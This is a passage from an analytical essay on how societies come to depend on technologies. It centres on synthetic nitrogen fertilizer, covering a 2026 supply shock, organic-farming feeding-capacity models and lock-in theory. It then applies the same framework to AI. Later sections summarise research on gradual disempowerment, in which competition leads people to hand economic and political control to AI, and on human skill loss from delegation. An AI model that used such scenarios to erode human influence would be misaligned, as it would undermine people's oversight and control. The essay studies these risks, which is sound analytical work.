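China's fertilizer factories were probably even more important. The Chinese government had restricted urea exports since 2021 to keep prices low at home, and shipments fell from over 5 million tonnes that year to 0.26 million in 2024, before recovering to 5.8 million in 2025. China could export more in 2026 by relaxing its rules, and weak demand at home left it with urea to spare. Without this reserve, supply would have responded slowly, because ammonia plants elsewhere usually run at 85 to 95 percent of capacity when prices are high, and a new one takes three to five years to build.

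Farmers adjusted too. In April an industry group in Western Australia expected the area planted with wheat to fall by 14 percent as growers moved to crops that need less fertilizer. French farmers were turning away from maize, and analysts expected Brazilians to use less fertilizer or buy cheaper kinds. European wheat growers could skip a late dose of nitrogen. Skipping it mainly lowers the grain's protein content, so a harvest can be less nutritious even if it weighs nearly as much as usual.

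Subsidies protect the farmers who receive them by moving part of the shortage elsewhere. Arita and colleagues estimated that new subsidies in South America and Southeast Asia would raise the world price of urea by up to $55 a tonne. Export restrictions could raise the price more. If Russia, Egypt and Indonesia had together withheld another 3.5 million tonnes, it would have risen by $134 a tonne. Governments that try to protect their own farmers can turn a moderate shortage into a severe one for countries that depend on imports.

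### The crops of 2027

FAO reports that fertilizer was least affordable between April and June, and expects the world to produce less nitrogen fertilizer in 2026 than in 2025. Many farmers who had to buy after the spring were buying for crops they will harvest in 2027. Brazil, for example, imports much of its urea between October and January for maize planted early in the new year. Economists at North Dakota State University calculated that if the strait stayed closed through 2026, Brazil's urea imports between April 2026 and March 2027 would fall by 27 percent, compared with 9 percent in 2022. Cheaper urea from other exporters may have limited the 2022 drop.

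FAO reported in December that high fertilizer and fuel costs were discouraging farmers in several major producing countries from planting more winter wheat. South Africa's maize area could shrink by about 10 percent, though the outlook in Argentina is good. Fertilizer supplies from other exporters are also uncertain. In November Egypt's fertilizer producers learned that they would lose another 33 percent of their gas, after an earlier cut of 20 percent.

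Even if the 2027 harvest is poor, it will be hard to tell how much of the loss came from the fertilizer shortage. In August forecasters put the chance of a very strong El Niño at about 90 percent, and such events tend to bring dry weather to India, southern Africa and Australia. To separate the two effects, researchers will need to compare farms that had the same weather but different amounts of fertilizer, as they did in Sri Lanka.

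### From a partial loss to a total one

The good harvest of 2026 is weak evidence about how much the world depends on synthetic nitrogen, because the last kilograms a farmer applies add the least grain. Suppose all 9.7 million tonnes of nitrogen in the blocked urea had disappeared for a year and every farmer had used 8 percent less nitrogen. On the hypothetical field that normally gets 200 kilograms per hectare, the harvest would have fallen by 0.3 percent. Even a real loss several times larger would be hard to distinguish from the effects of the weather.

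The shock is better evidence about dependence on trade than about dependence on synthetic nitrogen. Many of the 1.07 billion people who eat food grown with imported fertilizer live in countries that normally buy from the Gulf. Those countries could often find other suppliers, although at a higher price, and this was harder for poor countries. Almost all the replacement urea came from other ammonia plants, which would not be available if the world stopped using synthetic nitrogen. Depending on a particular exporter is therefore much less serious than depending on the Haber-Bosch process.

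Some of the other buffers would still work after a total withdrawal, but only briefly or on a smaller scale. Grain stocks and the nitrogen left in the soil from earlier years would run down. Farmers could plant more soybeans, but people would still need cereals.

A permanent loss, however, might lead farmers to start rebuilding their farms around legumes and manure, which is not worthwhile for a single season. The shocks of 2022 and 2026 gave them little reason to do this, because a farmer who expects urea to become cheaper next year will buy less for now or plant a different crop.

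## Models of a world fed without synthetic nitrogen

If ammonia production stopped for good, farmers would have to get their new nitrogen from legumes and soil microbes. Modelled estimates of how many people the world's farms could then feed range from about three billion to 14 billion. With roughly today's diets and nitrogen losses, most estimates lie between three and five billion, far fewer than are alive now. The models in which everyone is fed also assume that people eat less meat, waste less food or return more nitrogen to the fields.

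### A legume crop on every field

In *Organic agriculture and the global food supply* (2007), Badgley, Moghtader and colleagues argued that organic farming could feed more than the 6.2 billion people alive at the time. They collected published comparisons of organic and conventional yields and multiplied the world's food production by the resulting ratios. On average, organic farms yielded 0.91 times as much as conventional ones in rich countries and 1.74 times as much in poor ones. The estimated food supply fell by 5 percent when they applied the rich countries' ratios everywhere and rose by 57 percent when they used separate ratios for rich and poor countries.

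The study also estimated whether there would be enough nitrogen. If farmers grew a legume crop between their food crops on 1,362 million hectares, nearly all the world's cropland, the legumes would supply 140 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, compared with the 82 million tonnes that synthetic fertilizer supplied at the time.

The agronomist David Connor rejected both calculations in *Organic agriculture cannot feed the world* (2008). He pointed out that most of the comparisons from poor countries set crops that received manure or compost against crops that received little or no fertilizer. They showed that nitrogen raises yields, which nobody disputed. Badgley and colleagues had then applied the yield ratio from these comparisons to the whole harvest of developing countries, whose farmers already used 70 percent of the world's fertilizer.

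The extra legume crop would often have nowhere to grow. Farmers in Bangladesh already harvested an average of 2.5 crops a year from the same land, so a legume would displace food. Where farmers grow only one crop a year, cold or drought usually prevents them from growing a second, including a legume.

Connor then calculated how many people legumes could feed if every field did get 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare from them.

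1. About a quarter of the nitrogen is lost, which leaves 75 kilograms.
2. At 1.8 percent nitrogen, that is enough for 4,170 kilograms of plant matter, of which 40 percent, or 1.7 tonnes, is grain.
3. Over 1,362 million hectares, and after taking off 10 percent for seed and storage losses, the harvest is about 2.1 billion tonnes.
4. At 500 kilograms per person a year, it feeds 4.2 billion people.

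If half the land could grow grain only every other year, the total would fall to 3.1 billion. Smil had reached 3.2 billion by a different method, using the yields of 1900.

Connor's criticism of the yield ratios is convincing, but his own result depends as much on the allowance of 500 kilograms of grain per person per year as on the nitrogen. That much grain contains more than 4,600 calories a day, about twice what a person eats, because the allowance includes animal feed. If each person had half as much grain and ate almost no meat, the same harvests would feed 6 to 8 billion people.

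### Assumed yields and calculated yields

*Strategies for feeding the world more sustainably with organic agriculture*, by Adrian Muller and colleagues (2017), takes FAO's forecast of food production in 2050, enough for more than nine billion people, and calculates how much land organic farms would need to match it. If organic yields are 8 to 25 percent lower than conventional yields, a complete conversion would increase cropland by 16 to 33 percent. Much of that land would come from forests.

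Muller and colleagues then modeled changes in diet and food waste. If farmers stopped growing feed on cropland and fed animals only grass and by-products, animal products would provide 11 percent of the world's protein instead of 38 percent. If people also halved food waste, a fully organic world would need no more cropland than the forecast for conventional farming, even if climate change moderately reduced yields.

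Nitrogen would probably still run short. The model tracks nitrogen but does not reduce harvests when there is too little. Its yields come from field comparisons in which organic farms could often obtain manure from elsewhere. However, the model also leaves out nitrogen from sewage, food waste and the air, so it overstates the deficit. The researchers were more confident about a mixed system, with 60 percent of production organic, half as much feed from cropland and half as much waste.

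Pietro Barbieri built a model in which yields do depend on nitrogen. Barbieri (2018), in *Can the availability of mineral nutrient be an obstacle to the development*, of organic agriculture, divided the world into squares about 10 kilometres wide and added up the nitrogen that legumes, microbes, manure, crop residues and the air would supply in each. Below the amount needed for the best organic yield, a crop's yield follows the rule

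yield = maximum organic yield × (nitrogen supplied ÷ nitrogen needed for that maximum)

In the model's fully organic world, crops were short of 36 million tonnes of nitrogen, and cropland produced 58 percent fewer calories. Food for people fell by only 37 percent because the model also adjusted livestock numbers. It removed 94 percent of pigs and poultry, which eat grain, and added cattle, sheep and goats, which turn grass into manure and milk. The share of crops used as feed dropped from 40 percent to 11 percent. With today's herds, full conversion to organic farming was impossible because the animals would have needed more feed than all the cropland produced.

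In a later version, published in 2021, Barbieri and colleagues estimated a loss of 36 percent, according to the website Resilience. Resilience contrasts this with a study by Morais and colleagues, which found that a fully organic world is feasible with enough supporting measures. *Nitrogen* (2021), a summary by the French agricultural research institute INRAE, reports that at least 60 percent of cropland could be organic if people reorganised livestock farming, halved food waste and cut average intake from 2,890 to 2,200 calories a day. The rest would still use synthetic nitrogen.

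Two of Barbieri's assumptions make the loss look larger. The first is that nitrogen cannot move from one square to another, although moving the surplus from areas with many grazing animals could increase food production by about 8 percent. The second is that yield is proportional to nitrogen supply, so a crop that gets half the nitrogen it needs yields half as much. Barbieri acknowledges that real crops usually lose less than that.

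### Europe in 2050

Billen, Aguilera and colleagues (2021), in *Reshaping the European agro-food system and closing its nitrogen cycle*, used a curve instead. They fitted it to half a century of European harvests:

Y = Ymax × F ÷ (F + Ymax)

Y is the nitrogen in the harvest, F is all the nitrogen reaching the soil, and Ymax is the yield a crop would approach with unlimited nitrogen, each in kilograms per hectare. If Ymax is 180, a field that receives 180 kilograms yields 90, and a field that receives 90 yields 60. Halving the nitrogen therefore reduces the harvest by a third, compared with half under Barbieri's rule.

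In one scenario, European farmers feed 601 million people in 2050 without synthetic nitrogen or imported feed. They use crop rotations that organic farmers already practise in each region. In much of western and central Europe, these rotations include two or three years of clover or alfalfa before cereals.

The cereal harvest, measured by its nitrogen content, falls by more than half, from 5.5 to 2.4 million tonnes. Europeans can manage with the smaller harvest because livestock now eat three-quarters of the protein in Europe's crops, as well as imported maize and soybeans. The scenario halves the livestock and cuts the share of dietary protein from meat, milk and eggs from 55 percent to 25 percent. Each person still has about 86 grams of protein available a day.

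The scenario also returns 70 percent of the nitrogen in human excreta to the land, a practice that European organic rules forbid. Billen and colleagues did not model phosphorus or potassium. The plan is easier because Europe would have about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person and another 75 million hectares of permanent grassland to feed cattle and sheep.

### Losing less nitrogen

The highest estimate comes from Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui (2023), in *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity depends on diets, land use and nitrogen management*. They treated the world's farmland as a single farm and calculated the largest population it could support. With synthetic fertilizer, it could feed 8 to 20 billion people, depending mainly on how much of the crop went to animals. With organic nitrogen, it could feed 3 to 14 billion.

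Nitrogen losses explain much of the difference between the low and high organic figures. Crops worldwide now take up 44 percent of the nitrogen that reaches cropland, and farmers recover 35 percent of the manure nitrogen they could spread on crops. In the optimistic case, these shares rise to 70 and 80 percent.

A simplified equation shows why this has such a large effect. Let B be the new nitrogen from legumes and microbes, e the share of nitrogen that crops take up, and r the share of the harvest's nitrogen that returns to the field in manure and waste. The nitrogen in the harvest, H, is then

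H = e × (B + rH), which gives H = eB ÷ (1 − er)

If B is 100 kilograms, the harvest contains 48 kilograms of nitrogen when e is 0.44 and r is 0.2, and 108 kilograms when e is 0.70 and r is 0.5. The second harvest contains more nitrogen than the legumes supplied because some nitrogen passes through the crop more than once. The values of r are only illustrations, but crop yields in the full model also rise two- to threefold between the low- and high-efficiency cases.

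In the model, organic farming could feed about five billion people with present diets, legume growing and waste recycling. Reducing nitrogen losses raises the total to about 7.5 billion. Increasing nitrogen fixation from 70 to 100 million tonnes a year and returning 30 percent of the nitrogen in food to farmland, instead of 5 percent, raises it to about 10.4 billion. Feeding no crops to animals, which lowers the share of dietary protein that comes from animals to about 20 percent, raises it to about 13.9 billion.

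Without synthetic nitrogen, giving up animals altogether would lower the total to 6.6 billion, because cropland would lose the nitrogen that grazing animals bring from grassland in their manure.

These are upper limits, because Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui assume that food always reaches the people who need it and take the 70 percent uptake from the best-performing countries. Worldwide, crop uptake and manure recovery have declined since 1961.

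### Comparing the assumptions

The table shows what each model changes. The 4.7 billion figure for Barbieri is converted from the 37 percent loss, using the 2015 population of about 7.4 billion.

| Model | Diet | Waste | Land | Legumes | People fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badgley and colleagues | As in 2001 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Extra crop on nearly all cropland | More than 6.2 billion |
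| Connor | 500 kg of grain per person a year | 10% for storage losses and seed | Unchanged | Extra crop, every year or every other year | 3.1 to 4.2 billion |
| Muller and colleagues, organic farming only | FAO forecast for 2050 | Unchanged | 16–33% more cropland | 20% of cropland | Over 9 billion, if nitrogen suffices |
| Muller and colleagues, with other changes | 11% of protein from animals | Food waste halved | No more than forecast | 20% of cropland | Over 9 billion, if nitrogen suffices |
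| Barbieri | Much less meat, more milk | Unchanged | Unchanged | As in organic rotations | About 4.7 billion |
| Billen and colleagues | 25% of protein from animals, plus fish | 70% of human excreta recycled | Unchanged | Regional organic rotations | 601 million Europeans |
| Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui, present practice | 35% of protein from animals | 5% of food nitrogen returned | Unchanged | Present fixation | About 5 billion |
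| Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui, best practice | About 20% of protein from animals | 30% of food nitrogen returned | Unchanged | Over 40% more fixation | 13.9 billion |

Only Badgley and colleagues find that everyone could be fed without changing diets, waste or land, and their result relies on yield ratios that do not apply to the farms in question. The other models in which everyone is fed combine higher fallback capacity, from legumes, sewage and careful use of manure, with lower required output, because people eat less meat and waste less food.

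Whether a change in diet lowers required output depends on what counts as a need. Nobody needs to get 55 percent of their protein from animals, so if only nutrition counts, much of today's feed is not required output. But people expect to eat meat, and livestock farmers have jobs and debts that depend on that demand. If these commitments also count as needs, people would have to give them up before society could abandon synthetic nitrogen.

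### Countries with little land

Smil's doubts about recycling and legumes were about poor, populous countries with little land, and a global total cannot show whether they were justified. In the 1990s, Bangladesh and Egypt had less than half the arable land per person that Europe would have in Billen's scenario.

Connor makes the same point about farms that grow rice and wheat on the same field each year. They need 300 to 400 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare to produce more than 10 tonnes of grain. A farmer who replaced one of the two crops with a legume would lose that crop's grain and still supply only part of the nitrogen the other needs. Barbieri's map shows some of the largest nitrogen deficits in Egypt, East Asia and Indonesia, though parts of the United States and western Europe also have large ones.

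The global models get around this problem by assuming trade. Barbieri assumes no trade barriers, and Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui assume that imports cover every regional shortage. Even in the European scenario, some densely populated countries import food from their neighbours. None of these models calculates prices, so they cannot show whether people in Bangladesh could afford the grain that Americans no longer fed to pigs. Smil's claim therefore still holds for a crowded country that has to feed itself. The models show only that such a country might cope if others produced a surplus and sold it cheaply.

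### Ammonia without fossil fuels

Giving up synthetic fertilizer can mean different things. Producers could stop using fossil fuels to make ammonia. Society could abandon the Haber-Bosch process itself, as the models assume, and rely on legumes for new nitrogen. Or farmers could stop adding nitrogen altogether, as on part of Broadbalk, though nobody proposes that for the whole world.

Only the change of energy source is under way on an industrial scale. Producers of "green" ammonia use renewable electricity to make hydrogen from water, then combine it with nitrogen in an ordinary Haber-Bosch plant. Farmers get the same product, so they don't need to change anything.

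On 18 November 2026, the Indian company ACME decided to build a $3.6 billion plant in Odisha that will make 760,000 tonnes of green ammonia a year from 2029. According to Mint's *Two projects are making India's green industry ambitions a reality*, the company had bid 49.75 to 64.74 rupees a kilogram (very roughly $570 to $740 a tonne) to supply Indian fertilizer makers. The lowest bid was about 10 percent above the price of ammonia from natural gas before the 2026 war raised gas prices. Mint describes these bids as the cheapest in the world by some margin, so they are not typical. Business Standard's *ACME Group's $3.6 bn green ammonia project in Odisha enters execution phase* notes that green ammonia still costs more than conventional ammonia and depends on policy support.

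A Saudi plant designed for up to 1.2 million tonnes a year was more than 90 percent complete in late 2025 and should start commercial production in 2027, according to MarineLink's *Yara Confirms US Ammonia Strategy*. The same companies planned a 2.8-million-tonne plant in Louisiana that would capture 95 percent of its carbon dioxide but still depend on natural gas. An Egyptian project of up to 74,000 tonnes a year relies on a German-funded auction to cover the gap between its costs and the market price, according to Menon in *UAE's Fertiglobe expects FID on Egypt Green Hydrogen project in 'coming months'*.

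The ACME plant's output will contain about 625,000 tonnes of nitrogen, roughly half a percent of what the world's farmers use. Supplying all the nitrogen they use would take about 190 such plants, which would cost about $680 billion if each cost as much as ACME's. Each tonne of green ammonia takes 10 to 12 megawatt-hours of electricity to make, so the plants would use around 1,400 to 1,700 terawatt-hours a year, or about 5 percent of the electricity the world now generates. Diets and farmland would not have to change.

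Green ammonia would also protect countries such as India from interruptions in gas supplies. It would not reduce dependence on the Haber-Bosch process, and could prolong that dependence by removing one of the main reasons to give the process up.

### A sudden stop and a gradual transition

The models describe farming after everyone has adapted to the loss of synthetic nitrogen. Barbieri assumes a steady state and does not study how the world would reach it. A model in which farms feed ten billion people is therefore little help in predicting what would happen if ammonia plants closed next month.

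If the supply of synthetic nitrogen stopped suddenly, the quickest remedy would be for people to eat the grain now fed to pigs and poultry. Farmers could slaughter many of these animals within months, and nitrogen left in the soil would help the first harvest. But fewer animals would produce less manure for fertilizer, and the grain would still have to reach people who could not pay for it.

Replacing the nitrogen would take longer. A farmer who sows clover for two or three years harvests no grain from that land, while the other fields run short of nitrogen. If every farmer did this at once, the world would at first have less grain than if they had sown only cereals. Cities would also need new systems to collect urine, which contains about 80 percent of the nitrogen people excrete, and farmers would have to move cattle closer to crops. Sri Lanka's farmers had only months to attempt such changes.

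Farmers could phase out synthetic nitrogen over several decades, starting with the nitrogen that adds least to the harvest. They could move livestock and establish legumes while synthetic fertilizer still supplied the other fields. Muller's and Barbieri's models suggest that about 60 percent of farming could become organic if diets and waste also changed. The remaining 40 percent would be much harder to convert, because each further conversion would increase the demand for manure and legumes while reducing the supply of nitrogen from conventional farms.

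More time helps only if the need for food does not grow faster than the capacity to produce it without synthetic nitrogen. Between 1961 and 2013, the animal protein in diets rose by 54 percent. According to Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui, farmers could not feed 8.9 billion people, even with unlimited synthetic nitrogen, if everyone ate as much animal protein as people in Western countries do.

Research on the alternatives has also lagged. Billen and colleagues write that the Haber-Bosch process put the food system on a path "from which we now have great difficulty to escape". They argue that for a long time its success left very little money for developing farming methods that could replace it.

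## Theories of why societies cannot return to a lower output

Historians, economists and social critics have offered several explanations of why people keep a technology they might prefer to give up. Some argue that growing populations, rebuilt cities and customers who come to expect more can raise required output above what the older methods could supply. Others explain why an industry stays with one design when another would do, or why a firm cannot give up a tool that its rivals use. Recent models of dependence on AI are mostly about lost skill.

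### Required output and fallback capacity

Let F stand for fallback capacity and R for required output. People can bear the withdrawal of a technology only while

F ≥ R

Lost skill lowers F, while growth in scale raises R. Either can reverse the inequality, and both can happen at once.

Suppose that actual output is 100 and that people with all the relevant skills could produce 52 without the technology. These numbers could also come from the estimate that 48 percent of humanity depends on fertilizer. The table shows what happens at two levels of need, and what happens if people also lose some of their skill.

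| Case | Actual output | F | R | F minus R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower need | 100 | 52 | 50 | 2 to spare |
| Higher need | 100 | 52 | 75 | 23 short |
| Lower need, some skill lost | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 short |

Giving up the technology reduces output by 48, or almost half, to F. If people need an output (R) of 50, they still have enough. If R is 75, they fall short by nearly a third of what they need. The loss is the same in both cases, so whether withdrawal is bearable depends on the gap between R and F, not on the size of the loss.

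In the third case, training would solve the problem by bringing F back to 52. It would do nothing when R is 75, because everyone in that case is already fully skilled. They would have to increase capacity by 44 percent, with more workers, land or hours, or reduce their needs.

The inequality compares totals, so some people can go without even when it is met. In North Korea, food rations in the towns fell much further than the harvest did. F and R also change over time, and F must not fall below R at any point during a withdrawal.

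The output a society needs to meet the commitments it won't break is usually harder to measure than the output it could produce without a technology. An agronomist can leave fertilizer off a plot and weigh the crop, but no similar experiment can show which commitments people would refuse to break. We therefore need to know what makes commitments grow and what makes them hard to reverse.

### Population growth and the return to foraging

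The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives a well-known answer in *Sapiens*, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *The Luxury Trap* (2016). Foragers in the Middle East began by camping for a few weeks to harvest wild wheat. Each generation stayed a little longer, until people lived in permanent villages. Settled women could have a child every year, and parents weaned babies early onto porridge. At least a third of children died before the age of twenty, but births still outpaced deaths, and the larger population soon consumed the extra wheat. Harari thinks that these farmers lived harder lives than their foraging ancestors.

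Harari gives two reasons why early farmers did not go back to foraging. The change took so many generations that nobody remembered living differently, and the population had grown. In his example, ploughing increases a village from 100 people to 110, so the village could return to foraging only if ten people volunteered to starve.

Forgetting lowers F, and population growth raises R. Population growth would prevent a return to foraging even if every villager were an expert forager, because land that can feed only 100 foragers cannot feed 110.

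Harari's question assumes a quick return. Over a generation or two, the village could have shrunk to 100 without anyone starving if couples had had fewer children or some families had moved away. But early farmers may have had little control over births, and moving became harder as their neighbours took up farming. Harari notes that one farming band was enough to start the spread of farming in a region. Farmers soon outnumbered foragers, who had to flee or start ploughing.

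In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow reject the idea that societies could not turn back once they took up farming. They call people's tendency to move freely in and out of cultivation "play farming", as The Immanent Frame explains. According to Not Even Past's *A False Dawn*, they point to societies that farmed, sometimes for centuries, and then returned to herding or foraging. By their account, the change from the first experiments to full farming took about 3,000 years in northern China, 3,000 to 4,000 in the Middle East and 5,000 in Mexico.

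The historian Walter Scheidel (2022), in *Resetting History's Dial?*, accepts that the shift to farming was slow and that some people reversed it, but argues that "even a trap that was slow in closing was, in the end, a trap". Population growth would have made the alternatives less feasible. Farmers also depended on buildings, heavy equipment and stores of seed they could not easily carry away. In the long run, farming let the human population grow roughly a thousandfold, far beyond what foraging could support.

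Both accounts can be right about different periods. While villages were small and wild food was plentiful, people could stop farming if they disliked it. Once the population had outgrown the wild food, stopping would have meant hunger. To find out when a region passed that point, archaeologists would have to compare its population with the number of people its wild food could have fed.

The argument applies more strongly to fertilizer than to the early villages. Harari's village has 10 percent more people than its old methods could feed, and some of them could look for land elsewhere. The world has more than eight billion people. Most models estimate that farming without synthetic nitrogen could feed three to five billion on roughly today's diets, and there is no empty land for the rest to move to.

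### Needs that a technology creates

Required output can also grow while the population stays the same. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich described how an industrial product can change people's surroundings until they cannot manage without it. He called this a radical monopoly.

In a radical monopoly, one type of product takes over how a need is met and shuts out what people could do for themselves. An ordinary monopoly limits only the choice of brands. If one company sells all the soft drinks in a country, a thirsty person can still drink water. Illich's main example of a radical monopoly is cars, which he wrote "create distance". They need wide roads, which cut through neighbourhoods and push destinations further apart, until walking is hardly practical in a city like Los Angeles.

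Suppose a woman can walk five kilometres a day (F) and needs to travel three for work and shopping (R). After planners rebuild her city around cars, R rises to fifteen while F stays at five. This is dependence by scale without population growth, and it could take decades to undo because the city would need rebuilding.

Illich also gives cases with different causes. In Mexico, families used to arrange funerals with only a gravedigger and a priest to help. The first funeral homes struggled to find customers because people still knew how to bury their dead. Then the funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and began selling complete packages, and by the time Illich was writing, legislators were making their services compulsory. Families still had the skill to bury their dead, and there were few enough dead for them to do so, but they were stopped by the law and the control of the cemeteries,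 both of which a government could change fairly quickly.

Illich also reports that owners built, or took full responsibility for building, 32 percent of one-family homes in Massachusetts in 1945 but 11 percent in 1970, although tools and materials had improved. He blames unions, building codes, mortgage rules and markets. But some families may have preferred to buy a finished house once they could afford one, and a decline in an older method does not prove that people could not return to it.

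Illich was quick to treat new needs as artificial, which led him to a bad forecast about food. He wrote in 1973 that feeding the world's growing population would make starvation worse by 1985, but the world's protein supply per person kept rising. His theory fits the crops that support rich countries' heavy demand for meat better than it fits the rice that feeds people in Bangladesh.

In *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025) apply similar ideas to digital technology. They argue that computers let governments and companies organise themselves in more complicated ways, and that these organisations then need computers to function. They call such irreversible steps "ratchet effects" and doubt that individuals can undo them alone. Their literature search excluded articles that took economic growth for granted, so it gathers support for the argument but does not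 test it.

### Lock-in to one technology among several

In a separate explanation, economists argue that technologies persist because each new user makes them more attractive to the next. Arthur (1983) showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* how this can lock a market into one option.

In his model, people replace an outdated machine when it wears out. They must then choose between technology A and technology B, and they cannot wait to see which does better. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies improve as more people adopt them.

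In an invented example, people who prefer technology A value it at 10 and technology B at 6, while the others value B at 10 and A at 6. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone.

1. At first, everyone chooses the technology they naturally prefer.
2. People arrive in random order, so one technology happens to get ahead.
3. Once A leads by five adopters, even people who prefer B choose A, because 6 plus 5 is more than 10.
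4. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead keeps growing.

If a few more people who prefer B had arrived early, B would have won. An observer could not predict the winner from people's preferences, and the winner may be the technology with less potential. Once B had lost, a small subsidy for it would no longer change anyone's choice. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can strengthen lock-in.

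Lock-in differs from dependence by scale because each person in Arthur's model needs one machine, and either technology can supply it. R stays the same, and the losing technology could have met it. People who are locked in either keep a worse machine or pay to convert, while people who give up a technology they depend on by scale go without. Arthur's model also leaves out any return to the old machine, since it assumes that people want to replace the old one.

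Railways show the difference between changing a standard and giving up a technology. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting railways use it. A country could convert its tracks to another gauge at great expense and still carry all its freight, but it could not carry that freight by horse and cart, no matter how many drivers it trained.

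Nitrogen involves both lock-in and dependence by scale. Chemists have improved the Haber-Bosch process for over a century, which makes it hard for any new way of fixing nitrogen in a factory to compete. If one did succeed, farmers would hardly notice, because their dependence by scale is a need for very large amounts of nitrogen from some industrial source, whichever process makes it. Lock-in has probably also kept F lower than it could have been by drawing research money away from the alternatives.

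### Competition between firms and states

An organisation may also keep a technology because its rivals have it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this pressure could lead people to hand most economic and political decisions to AI, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

They expect AI systems to become faster and better than people at choosing investments, managing supplies and responding to markets. A company that insists on close human oversight would then fall behind one that does not, and could go out of business. Investors would favour companies that can expand by copying software over companies that must train staff for years. Expecting this, firms and workers would invest less in human skills, which would make AI still more necessary. That drop in investment would lower F before AI has taken over the work.

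Competition can keep any single firm from giving up a technology even when society as a whole could give it up. Suppose two firms serve 100 customers between them and each could serve 50 without AI. With AI, either firm could serve all 100 at a lower price. If only one firm gave up AI, it would lose its customers to the other. To give it up together, the firms would need only a binding agreement or a law. They could then still serve all 100 customers between them, so F would equal R for the market as a whole.

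Dependence by scale begins if the lower price attracts 50 more customers who come to rely on the service. The two firms can still serve only 100 customers without AI, so an agreement to give up AI would leave 50 people without the service.

The same reasoning applies to states. Germany could hardly have given up ammonia synthesis on its own in 1914, when its enemies could still buy Chilean nitrate for explosives. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that governments have served their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make an agreement to limit AI harder to reach.

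The danger they describe is mainly a loss of influence, which could occur while output is growing. People might remain well off for a time through investments or welfare payments but have little say over what the economy produces. They might then be unable to withdraw AI even if F were above R, because the decision would no longer be theirs.

The argument relies heavily on the claim that those who resist a technology will eventually lose to those who adopt it. Farming suggests that some can resist and survive. Millions of organic farmers stay in business despite smaller harvests, helped by rules that let customers recognise and pay for their produce. But they work so little farmland that they hardly reduce the world's dependence on synthetic fertilizer.

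Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating work to AI does not by itself permanently remove human control. People may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Whether a society can end its dependence by scale depends mainly on how much those other ways could produce, since ten experts can preserve a skill but cannot do the work of ten thousand.

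### Models in which people lose their skills

Two papers from 2026 explain dependence on AI differently. In both, people delegate work to AI and become worse at doing that work themselves, which damages F.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe human capability H and the share of work that people delegate, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

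The first term is learning, which depends on the learning rate α and on the work people still do themselves, 1 − D. Learning is slow when skill, H, is close to zero, because people have little to build on, but the small number ε allows for some teaching from scratch. The second term is forgetting, at a rate β that applies to the delegated work. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when others are delegating.

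In simulations with 100 people, human capability stays above 0.80 as long as K, the AI's capability, is below 0.80. It then falls sharply, to 0.59 when K is 0.85, 0.16 when K is 0.90 and 0.05 when K is 0.95, so a slightly better AI can cause a large loss of skill. Park and colleagues measure AI capability by dividing AI scores on four professional tests by expert scores, and GPT-4 had reached 0.86 on this measure by March 2023.

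The researchers call the threshold near 0.85 a hypothesis that follows from the form of their equations. They took forgetting rates from studies of students, doctors, satellite-navigation users and pilots, but each rate is based on one measured decline, which cannot show whether skill falls gradually or collapses at a threshold. With internet access used to represent delegation, the model also closely fits mathematics scores in 15 countries over two decades. But schools changed in many other ways during that period, and the researchers say the fit does not prove that the internet caused the decline.

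Park and colleagues describe the loss as nearly irreversible and say that recovery could take centuries. The recovery time depends on the learning rate, α. Their equation implies that people who stop using AI completely and start with no skill would regain half of full capability after about 4.6/α. The national test scores give an α of 0.013, which means about 350 years if the rate is annual. With an α of 1 per year, recovery to that level would take less than five years. A rate estimated from changes in national test scores is a poor guide to how fast an adult can learn a trade from good teachers.

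Park and colleagues also tested rules that require people to do some of their work without AI. With K at 0.90, capability is 0.16 without such a rule, 0.31 if people do a fifth of tasks unaided and 0.53 if they do two-fifths. Suppose that F, the output without AI, is proportional to capability and that people at full capability could produce 52. Then F is about 8 without the rule, 16 with a fifth of tasks unaided and 27 with two-fifths. Even perfect practice could raise F only to 52, which is enough when R is 50 but not when R is 75. The model has no variable for how much work people need done, so it cannot be used to detect dependence by scale.

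*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes the choice of whether to check what AI produces as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off when everyone does it. Suppose two analysts each get 3 points if both check their AI's work and 2 if neither does. If only one checks, the careful analyst gets 1 and the careless one, who finishes sooner, gets 4. Each does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 points instead of 3.

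Hila adapts Arthur's theory to explain why the habit lasts. The benefit of delegating is

U = P(n)/C + rn

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P the quality of the results, C the effort it takes to get them and r the gain from working the same way as others. Arthur's technologies get better as more people use them, but in Hila's model quality eventually falls, because errors spread and people become less able to spot them. Suppose C is 10 and r is 0.1. If n grows from 10 to 50 while quality falls from 80 to 60, each user's benefit, U, still rises from 9 to 11.

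The paper presents no data, and Hila also describes less harmful outcomes, in which some users keep checking AI's work or institutions require them to. Such requirements could protect people's ability to judge the work but would not limit how much of it others come to need. If clients come to plan around ten reports a week, careful analysts who can write only two will fall short, however good their judgement is. Hila's model does not include this growth in demand.

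### Four conditions for dependence by scale

The inequality and the theories of what raises R suggest four conditions. A society depends on a technology by scale if all of them hold:

1. **The output meets a real need.** If people merely enjoy the extra output, they can lose it without falling below R.
2. **People have built lasting commitments on it.** They may have had children, taken on debts, signed contracts or built cities that they cannot maintain with less.
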